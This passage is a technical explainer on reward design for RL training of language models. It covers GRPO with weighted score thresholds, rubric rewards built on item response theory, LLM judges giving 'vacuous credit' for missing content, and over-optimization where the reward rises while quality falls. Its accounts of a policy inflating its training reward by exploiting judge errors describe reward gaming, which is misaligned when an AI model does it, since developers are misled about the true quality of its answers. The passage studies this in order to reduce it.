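Suppose four answers deserve 8, 7, 8 and 9, but the judge wrongly gives the first a 2. At each threshold from 3 to 7, the other three answers pass and get 0.577 each, and the first gets −1.732. At threshold 8, the two passing answers get 1 each and the others get −1. At threshold 9, the one passing answer gets 1.732 and the others get −0.577. The remaining thresholds don't separate the answers, so they add nothing. If all thresholds have equal weight, the answer scored 7 gets a total of 5 × 0.577 − 1 − 0.577, or about 1.31.

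The best version in the experiments uses unequal weights:

$$w_k = \sqrt{k}\,\Big(0.1 + 4\mu_k(1-\mu_k)\,e^{-\max(M-k,\,0)/2}\Big)$$

where $M$ is the group's median score, 7.5 in this case. Thresholds far below the median count for little, and higher thresholds count for more. The table compares the resulting advantages, rescaled so that every row has a standard deviation of 1.

| Scores and method | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
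|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 8, 9 (correct), GRPO | 0.00 | −1.41 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| 2, 7, 8, 9, GRPO | −1.67 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 2, 7, 8, 9, thresholds with equal weights | −1.68 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 2, 7, 8, 9, thresholds with median weights | −1.48 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 1.22 |

The judge's error makes GRPO reinforce answer 2, the worst of the four. Splitting the score changes almost nothing by itself, because the answer wrongly scored 2 still fails five thresholds that every other answer passes. The median weights restore the negative sign for answer 2, but the wrongly scored one still gets the strongest push.

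In training, the gains over GRPO were small. The median-weighted version raised the average score on three benchmarks from 46.9 to 48.1 for a 7-billion-parameter policy and from 44.2 to 44.9 for a 4-billion-parameter one. With equal weights, the larger policy reached 47.8. The paper's headline gain of 14.8% on one benchmark is relative to MaxRL, an algorithm that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation.

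Correcting noise may not be the main effect of these weights. When the judge scored each answer 16 times and MaxRL used the most common score, MaxRL's win rate on AlpacaEval rose only from 53.2% to 54.6%. The median-weighted version reached 57.2% with one score per answer. If noise had been the main problem, repeated scoring should have closed more of that gap. The extra weight on high thresholds could explain some of the remaining difference.

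The thresholds do have a theoretical advantage. In large groups, the equally weighted version maximizes

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\sum_k \arcsin\sqrt{P_k}$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that an answer scores at least $k$. This extends Davis and Recht's result for pass-or-fail rewards to several levels. Patel and colleagues show that ordinary GRPO with three levels and groups of two does not maximize any fixed quantity at all. The median weights break the guarantee again, however, because they depend on the whole group's scores.

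### What a verdict reveals about quality

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. Instead of adding points, they treat each criterion as an exam question and estimate the quality $z$ that best explains all of an answer's verdicts. The probability of meeting criterion $k$ is

$$P(v_k = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_k(z - b_k)\big)$$

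where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_k$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_k$ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training keeps updating it as the policy changes.

The method can separate answers that meet the same number of criteria. Suppose two criteria have difficulties of 0 and 2, both have a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard normal prior. An answer that meets only the harder criterion gets a quality estimate of 0.62, and one that meets only the easier criterion gets 0.43. If the difficulties are −2 and 0 instead, the order reverses. An answer that meets only the harder criterion gets −0.62, and one that meets only the easier criterion gets −0.43, because failing a very easy criterion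 is strong evidence of a bad answer.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over GRPO with added points. With two other policies, the change was −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run. The number of tied pairs fell by 2% to 58% across all three policies and all four data sets, but breaking ties did not reliably improve the policy. The effect on length was clearer, with typical answers 11% to 48% shorter than with GRPO, depending on the policy.

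Long rubrics also distinguish between answers less than their length suggests. Between 52% and 81% of criteria gave the same verdict for every answer in a group. When the reward is a sum of points, these criteria cancel out in GRPO, so a ten-criterion rubric may separate the answers on only two to five criteria. Yazdani and colleagues could therefore judge only half the criteria, chosen for how informative they were likely to be, and still come within 0.1 points of GRPO with the full rubric.

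The main risk is that the estimate can give little weight to an important criterion, because discrimination measures how closely a criterion tracks overall quality, not how much it matters. For example, if good and bad answers about chest pain mention an ambulance equally often, that criterion has low discrimination and the estimate will largely ignore it. The method suits rubrics whose criteria all measure roughly the same thing. A safety requirement that an otherwise excellent answer can fail needs to be handled separately.

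### Credit for missing content

Adding criteria to a rubric increases its useful resolution only if the judge checks whether the response meets them. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent. The rubric requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The policy only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit, which the paper calls vacuous credit.

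In one experiment, a language model edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything that met it and leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only general statements were deleted and the required content stayed, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively.

If half of all answers had the required content and the judges gave credit at these rates, a verdict from GPT-4o-mini would carry only about 0.02 bits of information about whether the content was present, and one from GPT-5.4-mini about 0.09 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. These estimates are probably too low, because the test used only answers that had already earned credit. But they show how a rubric with many criteria can have many levels and still provide little information about content.

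In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, contains the required content and supports it with evidence. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score, so a confident tone cannot make up for missing content, as it could if the scores were added. Removing these evidence checks from the full method lowered scores on two medical benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.6 points, with one run each. The full method also changes the rubric during training and rewards answers from which another model can recover the key facts. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, it scored 13.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6 for GRPO, but Dr. GRPO scored 13.3 without any of these changes.

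### The top of the scale

*Chasing the Tail* (Junkai Zhang et al., 2025) argues that over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while quality falls, comes from failing to separate excellent answers from good ones. Errors at the top of the scale are a particular concern under the KL-penalised objective, because the optimal policy puts most of its probability on the highest-scoring answers. The table shows the average quality of the answers about the sky, whose true qualities are 0, 1, 2 and 3, when the reward gives two of them the same score.

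| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2.08 | 2.96 |
| A and B tied at 0.5 | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| C and D tied at 2.5 | 1.92 | 2.33 |

When the penalty is weak, giving the two bad answers the same score barely lowers average quality, because the policy rarely gives either. Giving the two correct answers the same score keeps average quality at or below 2.33 however weak the penalty becomes, because the policy remains twice as likely to give C as D. Judges that score most answers near the maximum cause this second kind of tie.

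The same calculation also supports coarser scales. A false difference between top scores changes the policy as much as a real one, so clustering reward-model scores can help when several answers are equally good.

Over-optimization can also begin well below the top of the score range. In Fan and Yoon's experiments with ordinary GRPO, the training reward rose while three stronger judges gave the policy lower scores, and the training judge kept giving credit for missing content throughout. A finer distinction between good and excellent answers would not have fixed this, because the training judge was failing to separate answers that met a requirement from answers that ignored it.

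The best number of levels can change during training. As the policy's answers become more alike, the judge's errors account for more of the differences between their scores, and GRPO magnifies those differences. A finer scale that allows scores like 8.5 would record the errors in more detail.

A new criterion can distinguish between excellent answers without causing this problem. For the sky question, a developer could award a point for explaining that short wavelengths scatter more than long ones. D would then score above C, and two differently worded versions of D would still tie, provided the judge checks the content. An overall mark from 1 to 10 doesn't guarantee either result.

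It is hard to know which criteria to add before the policy has written its best answers. During training, Rezaei and colleagues have a language model compare the current policy's answers with those from an earlier version and turn the differences into about eight new criteria per prompt. Policies trained this way did better than those trained on a fixed human-written rubric or a single overall score, with gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

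Extra levels at the top are worth having when the policy can write better answers and the judge recognizes them consistently. If experts see no difference between the top answers, or the judge reverses their order when it scores them again, giving them the same reward is more accurate.
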